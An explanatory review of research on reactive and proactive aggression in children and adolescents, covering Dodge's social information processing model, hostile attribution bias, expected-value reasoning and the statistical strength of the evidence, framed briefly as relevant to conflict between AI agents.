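# Reactive and proactive aggression: their different cognitive roots, and which of them conflict between AI agents would resemble

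## What are reactive and proactive aggression?

Psychologists distinguish reactive from proactive aggression by what prompts the act and what the person wants from it. Reactive aggression is harm done in anger or defence, in response to a perceived provocation or threat. Proactive aggression is harm done to achieve a goal, such as goods, status or control, and it needs no provocation. Most of the research concerns children and adolescents. The distinction matters for conflict between AI agents because the two kinds seem to call for different remedies. For example, clearing up a misunderstanding may calm someone who is angry, but it gives a robber no reason to stop.

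Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in *Human Aggression*, define aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must believe that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. A punch that misses is therefore aggression, but an accidental knock that hurts someone is not. They reserve "violence" for extreme aggression, so a child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent.

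Two boys in a playground illustrate the two kinds of aggression. Sam is waiting in a queue when another boy bumps into him from behind, and Sam turns round and shoves him. Leo wants a ball that a smaller boy is holding, so he shoves the boy and takes it. Both shoves fit the definition of aggression. Sam's is reactive because it would not have happened without the bump. Leo's is proactive because nobody had done anything to him, and he would not have shoved the smaller boy if the boy had handed over the ball.

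Older writing calls what Sam did hostile, affective, emotional or impulsive aggression, and what Leo did instrumental or premeditated aggression. Anderson and Huesmann point out that these labels overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing, since one pair stresses anger, another planning and another provocation. They also doubt that real acts fall neatly into two types.

### Frustration and reward

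The idea behind reactive aggression goes back to *Frustration and Aggression*, a 1939 book by the psychologist John Dollard and colleagues. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, the book claimed that frustration always leads to aggression and that frustration always comes before aggression. Both claims were too strong. In *Frustration Aggression Theory*, Grimm (2008) cites later work in which a blocked goal led to aggression only when the block was unexpected. Leo is a counterexample to the second claim, unless wanting a ball he doesn't have counts as frustration.

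Leonard Berkowitz kept a weaker version of the hypothesis in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989). He argued that frustration makes people inclined to aggress to the degree that it feels bad, and that this can happen even when nobody aimed the frustration at them. Believing that the other person did it on purpose matters partly because it makes the experience more unpleasant. On this view, Sam could lash out over a bump he knows was an accident if it hurt enough.

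Albert Bandura argued that people learn aggression by watching others use it, and that they keep using it when it is rewarded. This explanation doesn't require anger, and it fits bullying and armed robbery better than a flash of temper. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Kenneth Dodge (2024) treats the long argument between the two camps as largely settled: Berkowitz was right about reactive aggression and Bandura about proactive aggression. Dodge is the main author of what has become the standard account, so he is judging a debate in which he took part.

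### Six steps from cue to act

The standard account, the social information processing model, combines both traditions in one sequence. Dodge took the idea from Herbert Simon, who described problem-solving as a series of mental operations. He published the first version in 1986 and a revision with Nicki Crick in 1994. *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior* (Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro, 2021) lists the six steps of the 1994 version. A child notices cues, interprets them, sets a goal, thinks of possible responses, evaluates them and carries one out. Memories of earlier encounters influence every step.

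Noticing comes first because a bump involves more details than anyone can take in, such as the other boy's face, whether he tripped, who was behind him, and who laughed. If Sam notices the laugh but not the trip, he starts the next step with biased evidence.

At the second step, Sam interprets the bump. Hostile attribution is the judgement that another person's harmful act was meant to harm. It is a bias only when someone makes it more often than the evidence warrants. If the other boy did barge into Sam on purpose, Sam's judgement is correct, but his shove is still reactive aggression. On the standard account, reactively aggressive children typically go wrong in these first two steps. Dodge describes working as a therapist on a psychiatric ward in the 1970s, where he tapped a 12-year-old patient on the shoulder from behind and the boy spun round and punched him in the stomach. A second later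 the boy recognised Dodge, whom he liked, and apologised.

Leo can see that the smaller boy with the ball means him no harm. His thinking becomes distinctive at the third step, when he chooses a goal. Researchers separate instrumental goals, such as getting the ball, from relational ones, such as staying on good terms with its owner, and Leo's goal is instrumental. Sam has a goal too, but Santone, Crothers and colleagues, in *Using Social Information Processing Theory to Counsel Aggressive Youth*, describe the goals of reactively aggressive children as attempts to get rid of a bad feeling.

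The fourth step is thinking of possible responses. According to Santone and colleagues, proactively aggressive children can often think of friendly options, such as asking for a turn, whereas reactively aggressive children find it harder to think of alternatives. If so, Leo's problem is more that he prefers aggressive options than that he can't think of friendly ones.

That preference belongs to the fifth step, evaluation, and here the model has some arithmetic. Reid Fontaine and Dodge proposed that each possible outcome of an act gets a score, which is the expectancy of the outcome (how likely it seems) multiplied by its value (how much the person wants or dreads it). The scores add up to an overall acceptability for the act:

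acceptability = the sum, over all outcomes, of expectancy × value

Suppose Leo thinks that a shove has a 0.9 chance of getting him the ball, which he values at +5, and a 0.3 chance of getting him a telling-off, which he values at −4. The shove scores 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3. Another child might make the same forecasts but also see a 0.9 chance that the smaller boy will cry, and value that at −6. For that child, the shove scores 3.3 − 5.4 = −2.1. The numbers are invented, and Dodge presents the formula as a heuristic, not as a sum that children consciously work out. Under this formula, a child can come to proactive aggression either by expecting too much from a shove or by forecasting its effects correctly and not minding the harm.

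A child goes ahead with an act if it clears a threshold of acceptability. If no act clears the threshold, the child looks for another response or lowers it. Tiredness, alcohol and an angry mood also lower the threshold, and a watching teacher raises it. The sixth step is carrying out the chosen act, which takes some skill. A child who decides to ask for the ball back may ask too meekly to get it.

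*Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression* (Crick and Dodge, 1996) tested three predictions that follow from linking the two kinds of aggression to different processing steps. Only reactively aggressive children should show a hostile bias when they judge provocations. Only proactively aggressive children should take a relatively favourable view of aggression and its consequences. Proactively aggressive children should also choose instrumental over relational goals more often than nonaggressive children do. Much of the account depends on the first two predictions each holding for only one kind of aggression. If hostile bias were equally associated with both kinds, it would still help to explain why children hurt each other, but it would not distinguish the two kinds.

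Even in Dodge's account, the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression is less clear than these predictions suggest. A child who sees hostile intent hits back only if the child also judges that it will do some good, for instance by stopping the other child from doing it again. Dodge reports that depressed children may see just as much hostility but think retaliation is a bad idea. So Sam's shove has an expected benefit too. Outcome expectancy is what a person expects an aggressive act to bring, including rewards, punishments and an end to the other person's behaviour, and an angry child may be counting on the last of these.

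Verhoef and colleagues argue that a highly aroused child may go straight from a cue to a habitual response, without judging intent, setting a goal or evaluating the response. They propose that children switch between this automatic mode and a slower, reflective one depending on their arousal. Critics had also faulted the 1994 model for neglecting emotion. In Dodge's recent version, the third step has become "energized emotion", which includes the goal.

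### How researchers measure each piece

The shortest measure of the two kinds of aggression is a six-item rating scale for teachers that Dodge and John Coie published in 1987. *Do My Reactions Outweigh My Actions?*, a study that had parents complete the scale instead, lists all six items. The three reactive items cover striking back when teased, overreacting angrily to accidents and blaming other children for fights. The three proactive items cover threatening or hitting others, turning the group against one child and using physical strength to dominate.

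A child who "overreacts to accidents" is very nearly a child who treats accidents as attacks, so the scale for reactive aggression also measures a little of the hostile attribution that is meant to explain it. Some of any correlation between the two could come from this overlap in wording.

For older children and adults, researchers mostly use the Reactive-Proactive Aggression Questionnaire (RPQ). Raine and colleagues developed it with 334 boys aged 16 (*The Reactive-Proactive Aggression Questionnaire*, 2006). People rate how often they have done each of 23 things, from 0 (never) to 2 (often). Eleven items make up the reactive score and twelve the proactive score. Some items describe the same act and differ only in the reason for it. For example, one item is about yelling at people who were annoying, and another is about yelling at people to make them do things (quoted in *The Effect of Childhood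 Poly-Victimization on Adulthood Aggression*). Other proactive items are about hurting someone to win a game and fighting to show who is on top.

Some of the reactive items fall outside Anderson and Huesmann's definition of aggression. The parent version of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Reactive and Proactive Aggression Questionnaire* includes items on having temper tantrums and becoming angry when frustrated. A child could score on both without trying to hurt anybody, so a high reactive score partly measures temper.

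Researchers measure hostile attribution using ambiguous provocations, which are harms whose intent is unclear. In Dodge's original version, published in 1980, boys imagined that another boy had spilt milk on their lap or touched them on the shoulder from behind. They explained why he might have done it, then said what they would do next. The researchers coded each explanation as hostile or benign. Later versions replaced the spoken stories with videos, or with a child actor who knocked over the participant's puzzle. A child's score is essentially the share of provocations that the child attributes to hostility.

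The wording of the question can change that score. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a Brazilian cohort study, just over two-thirds of the four-year-olds attributed hostile intent. The researchers suspect that some did so because they were asked a closed question about whether the character was mean. The setting also matters. A child who answers questions in a quiet room has time to reflect, and Verhoef and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the measures explain some children's aggression much better than others'.

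To study the later steps, researchers describe a situation and ask what the child would want from it, or describe an aggressive response and ask what would follow. Dodge's examples of what may be at stake include getting the ball back, being liked, feeling good about oneself, and doing what is right. The family therapy review *Involving Parents in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* cites a 1986 study by David Perry and colleagues in which aggressive children were more confident than others that aggression would bring tangible rewards and reduce bad treatment by other people. Confidence about rewards fits Leo, but confidence about reducing bad treatment could fit Sam just as well, so researchers can't tell from a score that combines them which kind of aggression the confidence goes with.

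### What a correlation of .17 means

Nearly all the evidence is correlational. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Researchers in this field call about .10 small, .30 moderate and .50 large. Many reported correlations between hostile attribution and aggression are close to .17.

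Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. For a correlation of .17, that means about 3% of the variation in aggression between children goes with variation in hostile attribution. The other 97% goes with other things, including measurement error. If scores are bell-shaped, about 55 of every 100 children in the upper half for hostile attribution would also be in the upper half for aggression, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

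| Correlation | Shared variation | Of 100 children in the upper half on one score, number in the upper half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53 |
| .17 | 3% | 55 |
| .30 | 9% | 60 |
| .50 | 25% | 67 |

A link of that size is too weak to predict which child will hit someone, but it can still be real and can matter across a large population. Imperfect measures also lower correlations. In *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children*, children's own RPQ answers correlated with their teachers' ratings at .54 for reactive aggression and .66 for proactive aggression. When two reports of the same behaviour correlate only this strongly, a single habit of thought will not predict the behaviour at .90.

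A weak correlation across children also leaves open whether seeing hostile intent affects how a child acts in a particular quarrel. Dodge distinguishes the claim that the same child is more likely to retaliate when they see hostile intent from the claim that children who see it more often than their peers become more aggressive in general. Sam might shove only when he thinks a bump was deliberate, but think so no more often than other children do. A study that only compares children with one another would miss this link between his interpretation and his shoving.

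There is one more complication. Children who score high on one kind of aggression tend to score high on the other, so anything that goes with reactive aggression will usually show some link with proactive aggression too. Researchers deal with this by calculating a partial correlation, the association between two measures that remains after a third is held constant. Suppose that hostile attribution correlates at .20 with reactive aggression and at .15 with proactive aggression, and that the two kinds of aggression correlate at .70 with each other. The partial correlation with proactive aggression, holding reactive aggression constant, is

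(.15 − .20 × .70) ÷ √((1 − .20²) × (1 − .70²)) ≈ .01

The same calculation for reactive aggression, holding proactive aggression constant, gives about .13. The two correlations were similar before these adjustments, but now they differ enough that a researcher could report that hostile attribution is related only to reactive aggression. This result depends heavily on how strongly the two kinds of aggression correlate with each other. If they correlated at .40 instead of .70, the partial correlation with proactive aggression would be about .08.

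## Does seeing hostile intent predict reactive aggression only?

Children who often see hostile intent show somewhat more reactive aggression than other children. It is much less certain that this tendency, called hostile attribution, is linked only to reactive aggression. The evidence for that comes mainly from a few studies by Dodge and his colleagues, which found no clear link between hostile attribution and proactive aggression. In another of their studies, both reactively and proactively aggressive children showed hostile attribution.

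### Videos and free play

In the first of four studies published together in 1987, Dodge and Coie had teachers rate 259 elementary school children on the six-item scale to test whether reactive and proactive aggression could be told apart. The results were mixed, according to the review *Reactive and proactive aggression in children* (Kempes, Matthys and colleagues, 2005). The items sorted into a reactive set and a proactive set almost exactly as planned, but the two scores correlated at .76. The proactive factor also accounted for less of the variation than a single item would, which put it below the usual cut-off for a separate factor.

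Classmates' opinions supported the distinction better. In a sample of 339, children tended to reject both kinds of aggressive boys, but they saw only the proactively aggressive ones as leaders with a sense of humour. This suggests that the teachers' two scores reflect a real difference between boys, though not necessarily in how the boys judge intent.

Dodge and Coie tested how 117 boys judged intent. Four groups consisted of boys whom their classmates rejected: one group was reactively aggressive, one proactively aggressive, one both, and one neither. A fifth group consisted of average boys. Each boy watched videos of one boy provoking another, imagined being the victim and explained what the provoker had meant to do. The rejected but nonaggressive group served as a control, because being disliked could make any child suspicious.

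Dodge reports that both groups of reactively aggressive boys were about twice as likely as the others to see an ambiguous provocation as hostile, and about twice as likely to say they would respond aggressively. Boys who were only proactively aggressive showed neither pattern. The reactively aggressive boys were also worse at reading cues to intent. Dodge thinks aggressive children's difficulty is specific to recognising that someone means well, and that they detect real hostility faster than most children do.

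This study has two problems, and the first is that its groups were small. It divided 117 boys into five groups, an average of about 23 per group, and Kempes and colleagues note that sorting children this way usually produces a large group who show both kinds of aggression and only small groups who show one. The finding that proactively aggressive boys have no bias therefore depends on a small number of boys.

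The teachers' ratings were also a poor guide to what boys did when researchers watched them play. According to Kempes and colleagues, teacher-rated and observed aggression correlated at only .27 for each kind. When Dodge and Coie held the other kind of aggression constant, both correlations almost disappeared. So a boy whom teachers rated as reactively aggressive was somewhat more aggressive in play, but not specifically in a reactive way. A later study by Joseph Price and Dodge found a slightly higher partial correlation for reactive aggression, .23.

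Dodge and Coie's fourth study measured aggression by observation, which avoids both this problem and the overlap in wording between the teachers' scale and the attribution measure. The researchers filmed boys playing together for 45 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and the boys answered questions about intent between sessions. The films contained 551 acts of reactive aggression and 1,866 acts of proactive aggression, which included bullying and taking things by force. Across the 127 boys, hostile attribution correlated at .20 with the rate of reactive aggression and at .05 with the rate of proactive aggression. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, meaning that a correlation of that size would be unlikely if there were no real link.

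The correlation between hostile attribution and reactive aggression is statistically significant and the one with proactive aggression is not, but the two may not reliably differ, so we can't conclude that hostile attribution goes with reactive aggression only. With 127 boys, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of uncertainty, runs from about .03 to .36 for reactive aggression and from about −.13 to .22 for proactive aggression. The two ranges overlap a great deal, and the one for proactive aggression includes .17, the typical correlation for aggression of any kind.

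Testing the difference directly requires knowing how closely the two kinds of observed aggression correlate. Kempes and colleagues give a correlation of .48 from another playgroup study. At that value, a difference as large as the one between .20 and .05 would arise by chance about one time in ten, which falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because boys in the same playgroup provoke one another, so they are not independent cases. The free-play study is therefore consistent with the standard account, but it is weak evidence that seeing hostile intent predicts only reactive aggression.

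### Results that vary with age and sample

In the next large test, *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression*, Crick and Dodge sorted 624 children aged 9 to 12 into reactively aggressive, proactively aggressive and nonaggressive groups, then asked them about hypothetical provocations. Crick and Dodge describe all three of their predictions, about hostile bias, views of aggression and goals, as "at least partially supported".

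Kempes and colleagues report that the predicted link between hostile bias and reactive aggression appeared in children around age 11 but not in the younger children, aged 8 and 9. They mention no age limit for the other two predictions. Proactively aggressive children expected significantly better results from aggression, felt more confident that they could carry it out, and chose instrumental over relational goals.

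Dodge and Coie's results also varied with age. They found the link between misjudged intent and reactive aggression at around age 8 but not at around age 6. Kempes and colleagues suggest that children can't properly process information about other people's intentions until they are about 8, so differences between children show up only later. This would explain why Dodge and Coie found no link among six-year-olds, but not why Crick and Dodge found none at 8 and 9, when the ability should already be there. Chance is a simpler explanation, since a weak link often fails to reach significance when researchers divide their sample by age.

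The link between hostile attribution and aggression may also depend on temper. In *Anger and inhibitory control as moderators of children’s hostile attributions and aggression*, a study of 921 six-year-olds, hostile attribution went with more aggression only in children whose mothers described them as prone to anger. When mothers also rated the aggression, the link appeared only in children who were both prone to anger and poor at controlling their impulses. An average across all six-year-olds could therefore hide a link among those prone to anger. This fits the idea that hostile attribution leads to aggression through anger, although the study measured aggression in general, not reactive aggression specifically.

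In *Reactive and proactive aggression in school children*, Dodge, Lochman and colleagues (1997) report the result that fits the standard account least well. They sorted 585 boys and girls into reactive, proactive, combined and nonaggressive groups. Only the groups with reactive aggression had histories of physical abuse, early behaviour problems and trouble getting on with other children. These groups were also poor at noticing social cues and solving social problems. The groups with proactive aggression were the only ones that expected aggression to turn out well.

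Hostile attribution is missing from that list of differences because, according to Kempes and colleagues, the bias was present in both reactively and proactively aggressive children. Yet Dodge (2024) cites the same study as one of "dozens" that confirm a link with reactive but not proactive aggression. Large meta-analyses do not support that difference. The study does support other parts of the standard account. It distinguishes the two kinds of aggression at the first step of the model, noticing cues, and at the fifth, evaluating responses, but not at the second, where the child interprets the other person's intent.

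The 1996 and 1997 findings also differ on the fourth step, thinking of possible responses. Kempes and colleagues report that in Crick and Dodge's 1996 study, proactively aggressive children had trouble coming up with competent responses. In the 1997 study, the reactively aggressive children were poor at solving social problems. The two studies may have measured slightly different skills. Still, the most consistent finding across them is that proactively aggressive children expect more from aggression.

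Dodge, Lochman and colleagues also studied 50 violent boys with psychiatric problems and classified them as reactively or proactively violent. The two groups differed in their adjustment, in how they processed social information and in when their problems began. According to Kempes and colleagues, the reactive group's problems started about two years earlier. The difference in family history was less clear than among the schoolchildren, because both groups had experienced many early family problems and traumas.

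### Comparing a child with himself

All of these studies compare different children, and children who often see hostility may differ from others in many ways. Suppose one boy lives in a rough neighbourhood and sees hostile intent in six stories out of ten. He says he would hit back half the time, whether or not he thinks the harm was deliberate. Another boy lives somewhere quiet, sees hostile intent in two stories out of ten and never says he would hit back. The boy who sees more hostility is also more aggressive, but neither boy's response depends on whether he sees hostile intent.

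Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each child's answers to different stories. The child's neighbourhood, parents, intelligence and general temper stay the same from one story to the next, so they can't explain why the child would hit back in one story and not in another. But the stories can differ in more than how deliberate the harm seems. Being pushed into a puddle may seem more deliberate than being brushed against in a corridor, but it may also seem more painful, and the pain alone could make a child want to hit back.

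Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*. They followed 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries, starting at about age eight. In the third year, each child heard ten stories, such as one about being bumped into a puddle by another child while wearing new shoes. After each story, the child said whether the other child had acted by accident or on purpose, then chose one of three responses, one of which was aggressive.

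Children attributed hostile intent in 38.5% of cases and chose the aggressive response in 9.8%. They chose it 19.6% of the time when they thought the harm was deliberate and 3.7% of the time when they thought it was an accident. The link was statistically significant in all 12 groups. That consistency across places as different as Sweden, Kenya and Jordan is the best evidence that the link is not limited to American schoolboys.

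The size of the link within each child is harder to determine. Dodge and colleagues describe the two percentages as a comparison within the same child, but the figures appear to pool all the children's answers. Pooling the answers of the two boys in the example above gives aggressive responses in 3 of 8 cases of perceived hostility (38%) and 2 of 12 cases of perceived accident (17%), even though neither boy's response depends on perceived intent.

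A statistical model that accounted for which answers came from which child gave an odds ratio of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.96). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so perceived hostility raised the odds of an aggressive answer by about half. The two percentages imply an odds ratio of about 6.3, and the paper doesn't reconcile these odds ratios. Both link perceived hostility to more aggressive answers, but a five-fold increase in aggressive answers probably overstates the change within a single child.

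Perceived hostility also led to aggressive answers much more often in some places than in others:

| Group | Hostile intent seen | Aggressive response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Zarqa, Jordan | 54% | 19% |
| Durham, North Carolina (Hispanic) | 43% | 4% |
| Kisumu, Kenya | 38% | 28% |
| Trollhättan/Vänersborg, Sweden | 32% | 3% |
| Jinan, China | 17% | 3% |

Hispanic children in Durham saw hostile intent slightly more often than children in Kisumu did, but chose the aggressive response about one-seventh as often. This fits the later steps of the model, in which a child who sees hostility still has to judge whether hitting back is a good idea. Children in different places may have learned to judge this differently.

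The study can't show whether hostile attribution is linked only to reactive aggression, because the researchers didn't measure proactive aggression. The aggressive answers were all responses to a provocation. Mothers and children also reported everyday behaviour on a general aggression scale, with items such as getting into many fights, which could cover either kind. Children in Manila had the second-lowest rate of hostile attribution of the 12 groups, but both they and their mothers reported relatively high aggression. Dodge and colleagues suggest that another mechanism may be at work there. It could be proactive aggression, but the general scale doesn't separate the two kinds.

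### What children say and what they do

Asking a child to predict his own response has weaknesses. A boy who imagines milk being spilt on him isn't wet, angry or being laughed at, and he may give the answer he thinks the interviewer wants. If he has just said that the other boy did it on purpose, he may also say he would push him, just to be consistent.

In the 2015 study, the strength of the link between hostile attribution and aggression depended on how aggression was measured and who reported it. Children's hostile attribution scores correlated at .42 with the aggressive responses they chose in the same stories, at .24 with their ratings of their own everyday aggression that year and at .13 with their mothers' ratings. When the researchers controlled for earlier aggression, hostile attribution still predicted children's later ratings of themselves but did not significantly predict their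 mothers' ratings (standardised effect .04). Mothers miss much of what happens at school, so their ratings may underestimate the link, while the children's ratings may exaggerate it because the same child answered both sets of questions.

Earlier aggression also predicted later hostile attribution. Children who fight a lot may make enemies, and then be right to expect hostility from them. Dodge and colleagues think that aggression and hostile attribution probably influence each other.

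In an experiment published in 1980, Dodge observed how boys responded to a staged provocation. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, competing with an unseen boy next door. During a break, he heard a recording that he took to be the other boy entering his room, followed by a crash. In one version the other boy said he would mess up the puzzle, in another he tried to help and dropped it, and in the third he gave no hint of his intent. The experimenter then left the participant alone with the other boy's unfinished puzzle and secretly filmed him.

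| What the recording suggested | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Nonaggressive boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate damage | 47% | 40% |
| No clear intent | 20% | 7% |
| An accident while helping | 0% | 0% |

Wrecking the other puzzle was probably not proactive aggression, even though the boys were competing for a prize. Boys who had lost just as much by accident had the same opportunity to sabotage a rival, but none of them did, so perceived intent clearly mattered.

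The difference between aggressive and nonaggressive boys is less certain. It appeared mainly when the intent was unclear, as the theory predicts, but it may depend on very few boys. The percentages in the table all fit groups of 15, and in a group that size 20% would be three boys and 7% would be one. Dodge also didn't separate reactively aggressive boys from proactively aggressive ones, so the experiment can't show which of them would have retaliated.

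*The dyadic nature of social information processing* (2001) combines observation of real behaviour with a comparison of how the same boy treated different peers, which the other studies have only separately. The researchers brought together 11 groups of six boys who already knew one another, which gave 165 pairs, for play sessions and interviews on five consecutive days. A boy's reading of intent varied reliably with the peer he was judging. When he saw a particular peer as hostile, he showed more reactive aggression towards that peer. This held even after the researchers allowed for how aggressive the boy was in general and how much aggression the peer attracted from everyone.

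Other observations also suggest that much aggression is specific to particular relationships. Kempes and colleagues describe a study of playgroups of six boys in which half of all aggressive episodes took place in only 20% of the pairs. Even among the most aggressive boys, 46% of their aggression occurred in a fifth of their relationships. Most studies measure a general tendency to see hostility, so their measures would not detect a boy who trusts four of his playmates and fights with the fifth.

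A boy who sees a particular peer as hostile may be right rather than biased, though. The peer may be hostile to him while treating everyone else well, and the 2001 study's adjustments for each boy's general behaviour would not rule this out. The study therefore supports the claim that boys react aggressively to peers they see as hostile, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about those peers.

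### Does the link hold in adults?

*Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults* (Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling, 2019) reviewed 25 studies of people ranging from students to forensic psychiatric patients and found small to medium associations between hostile attribution and aggression across these groups. The link therefore appears in adults as well as children, but this finding concerns aggression in general and doesn't show that the link is specific to reactive aggression.

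Dodge cites this review as evidence of robust, moderate-sized effects, but Klein Tuente and colleagues call their own conclusions preliminary. Most of the studies measured attribution and aggression at the same time, so they can't show which came first, and the quality of the attribution measures varied.

Many adult studies also rely on people's descriptions of their own aggression. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, a study of 67 adults, people who interpreted situations as hostile also described themselves as more aggressive (r = .36), but their interpretations did not correlate with how aggressively they behaved in the laboratory. Paying more attention to angry faces correlated with aggressive behaviour (r = .29) but not with self-described aggression. The sample was small, and only 53 people had scores for behaviour. If larger studies find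 the same thing, part of the link between hostile attribution and aggression in adults may reflect how people describe themselves more than how they act.

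## Does proactive aggression follow its expected payoffs?

Children and adolescents who use more proactive aggression tend to expect to gain more from it, although the link is modest and some studies have not found it. In the standard account, they also act on those expectations, which is harder to show. Some very aggressive adolescents stand out more for how little the negative consequences bother them than for what they hope to gain.

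### The choice as a sum

Dodge's formula for judging an act adds up any number of outcomes. For a simple case of proactive aggression, two outcomes are enough:

expected value = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

Suppose Leo thinks shoving another boy has a 0.8 chance of getting him the ball, which is worth 5 to him. He also sees a 0.2 chance of a punishment, which he values at −6. The shove is worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, so he shoves the boy. The next day a teacher is standing nearby, and Leo puts the chance of punishment at 0.8. Now the shove is worth 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so he leaves the boy alone. On both days, Leo thought the boy meant him no harm.

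With these invented numbers, Leo stops shoving once the chance of punishment passes about 67%. He would stop much sooner if he had a good alternative. If asking politely gets him the ball half the time and costs nothing, asking is worth 2.5, and the shove is better only while the chance of punishment is below 25%. (If the other boy might strike first, Leo's best move would also depend on what he thinks the boy intends.)

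In a 1983 study by Peter Renshaw and Steven Asher, children couldn't name their goals before they had thought of a response. They described what they would do, and the interviewer had to ask why. This is a reason for caution about all the interview evidence, since a child may work out the purpose of an act only after choosing it.

### Eleven playgroups

A 1998 playgroup study tested both parts of the standard account on the same boys. Researchers formed eleven groups of six African-American eight-year-old boys who already knew each other. Each group played together for 45 minutes a day, five days in a row. Trained observers coded the videotapes for proactive aggression, reactive aggression and victimisation, and interviewers asked the boys about intent and likely outcomes after the second and fourth sessions.

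Boys with high rates of proactive aggression expected good results from aggression and assertion. They asserted themselves often and rarely gave in. Boys with high rates of reactive aggression tended to see hostile intent in others, and other boys often picked on them. Boys who were often picked on also tended to see hostile intent, but they expected aggression and assertion to turn out badly.

These results match the standard account closely, and the aggression scores came from observed behaviour rather than teachers' impressions. But the measure of expected outcomes combined aggression with assertion, so a boy could score high because he expected standing up for himself to work. The interviews also took place after the boys had begun playing together, so a boy who had spent two afternoons successfully taking toys from the other five had good reason to say it worked.

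The study had the same design as the 2001 playgroup study that linked reactive aggression to seeing a particular peer as hostile, so both probably describe the same 66 boys. The two studies are therefore probably not independent.

### Delinquent adolescents and disliked classmates

In *Proactive and reactive aggression in delinquent adolescents*, Smithmyer and colleagues (2000) looked for the same pattern in 86 incarcerated boys aged 13 to 18. The boys listened to recorded stories and said what they thought aggression would bring, while staff rated how reactively and proactively aggressive each boy was. Positive expectations were related to proactive but not reactive aggression.

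The result was the same whether the stories described proactive or reactive acts. Reactively aggressive boys weren't especially hopeful that hitting back would work in the reactive stories, though they should have been if they were counting on their punches to stop the teasing. This suggests that reactive aggression doesn't depend on unusually high expectations of what hitting back will achieve.

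The difference was less clear among the 58 detained girls, aged 12 to 18, whom Marsee and Frick (2007) studied in *Exploring the Cognitive and Emotional Correlates to Proactive and Reactive Aggression*. The correlations below are for overt aggression, such as hitting and threatening:

| What the girls reported | Correlation with proactive aggression | Correlation with reactive aggression |
|---|---|---|
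| Expecting aggression to succeed | .31 | .20 |
| Expecting punishment | −.47 | −.41 |
| Seeing hostile intent | .03 | .14 |

Expected success correlated significantly with proactive aggression (.31) but not with reactive aggression (.20). But in a sample this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. When Marsee and Frick held the other kind of aggression constant, expected success had a standardised effect of .32 for proactive aggression, just short of significance, and −.01 for reactive aggression. Much of the apparent difference therefore comes from the adjustment, as it did with hostile attribution.

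Expected punishment had the stronger link. Girls who thought they would get away with aggression showed more of both kinds, so at least one of the payoffs in the formula may matter for angry aggression too. Hostile attribution had no significant link with either kind.

Not every study finds even a small difference in expected rewards between reactive and proactive aggression. In a 2007 study of adolescents, the two differed very little in how they related to expected reward, empathy or self-rated social competence.

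This evidence is also partly circular. Proactive aggression is defined as aggression for gain, and an adult who sees a boy profit from a shove is more likely to rate the shove as proactive. Some link with expected gain is therefore built in, so a correlation of .31 looks rather low.

In *Actualization of Social Cognitions into Aggressive Behavior toward Disliked Targets*, Peets, Hodges and Salmivalli (2011) avoided some of these problems by asking about one particular victim. For each of 195 fifth-graders, they identified a classmate the child disliked and asked what the child thought about being aggressive to that classmate. The disliked classmates reported how aggressively the children treated them, at the start and again within a year.

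Aggressive thoughts predicted an increase in aggression only when the dislike lasted. In those cases, hostile attribution predicted the increase most strongly for children who were already reactively aggressive. Self-efficacy, a child's confidence in their ability to carry out the aggression, predicted it most strongly for those who were already proactively aggressive. This is one of the better results for the standard account, because the thoughts came before the change in behaviour, and different children reported the thoughts and the behaviour.

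However, self-efficacy is only part of the expected value. A boy may be sure he can push someone over but doubt that he will gain anything by it. Children were also most likely to act on their thoughts when the disliked classmate was reactively aggressive. A victim who hits back should make aggression less worthwhile, so the simple expected-value formula predicts the opposite, unless the children enjoyed provoking an outburst.

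### More success, bigger prizes or less concern

Writers on proactive aggression often fail to distinguish three claims: that proactive aggressors expect more success, that they value the gains more, and that they care less about the victim. Any one of these differences could be enough to make a child shove another. In the invented example below, every child expects a 0.2 chance of a punishment with a value of −6 and knows the victim will be upset.

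| Child | Chance of success | Value of the ball | Cost to the child of upsetting the victim | Value of shoving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary child | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Expects more success | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Values the ball more | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't care about the victim | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1.3 |

The last three children would all shove. If the true chance of success is 0.5, learning this would dissuade only the child who overestimates it, because the other two already put it at 0.5.

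The best-known evidence that aggressive children expect more success from aggression is a 1986 study by David Perry and colleagues, described in Matthys and Schutter's *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs in the Occurrence of Aggressive Behavior* (2025). Children in the fourth to seventh grades imagined being aggressive to a particular classmate, then rated how sure they were of six consequences: tangible rewards, an end to bad treatment, adults' approval, classmates' approval, the victim's suffering and feeling pleased with themselves. Aggressive children were surer than others that aggression would bring tangible rewards and end bad treatment.

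One of Perry's co-authors had already reported the same pattern in a master's thesis, *Role of Perceived Self-Efficacy and Outcome-Expectancies in the Mediation of Aggressive Behavior* (Rasmussen, 1985). Aggressive children also said that they found aggression easier to carry out and harder to hold back. Finding aggression easy suggests a confident child, while struggling to hold it back suggests one who loses his temper. The study didn't separate reactive from proactive aggression, so the sample may have included both kinds of children.

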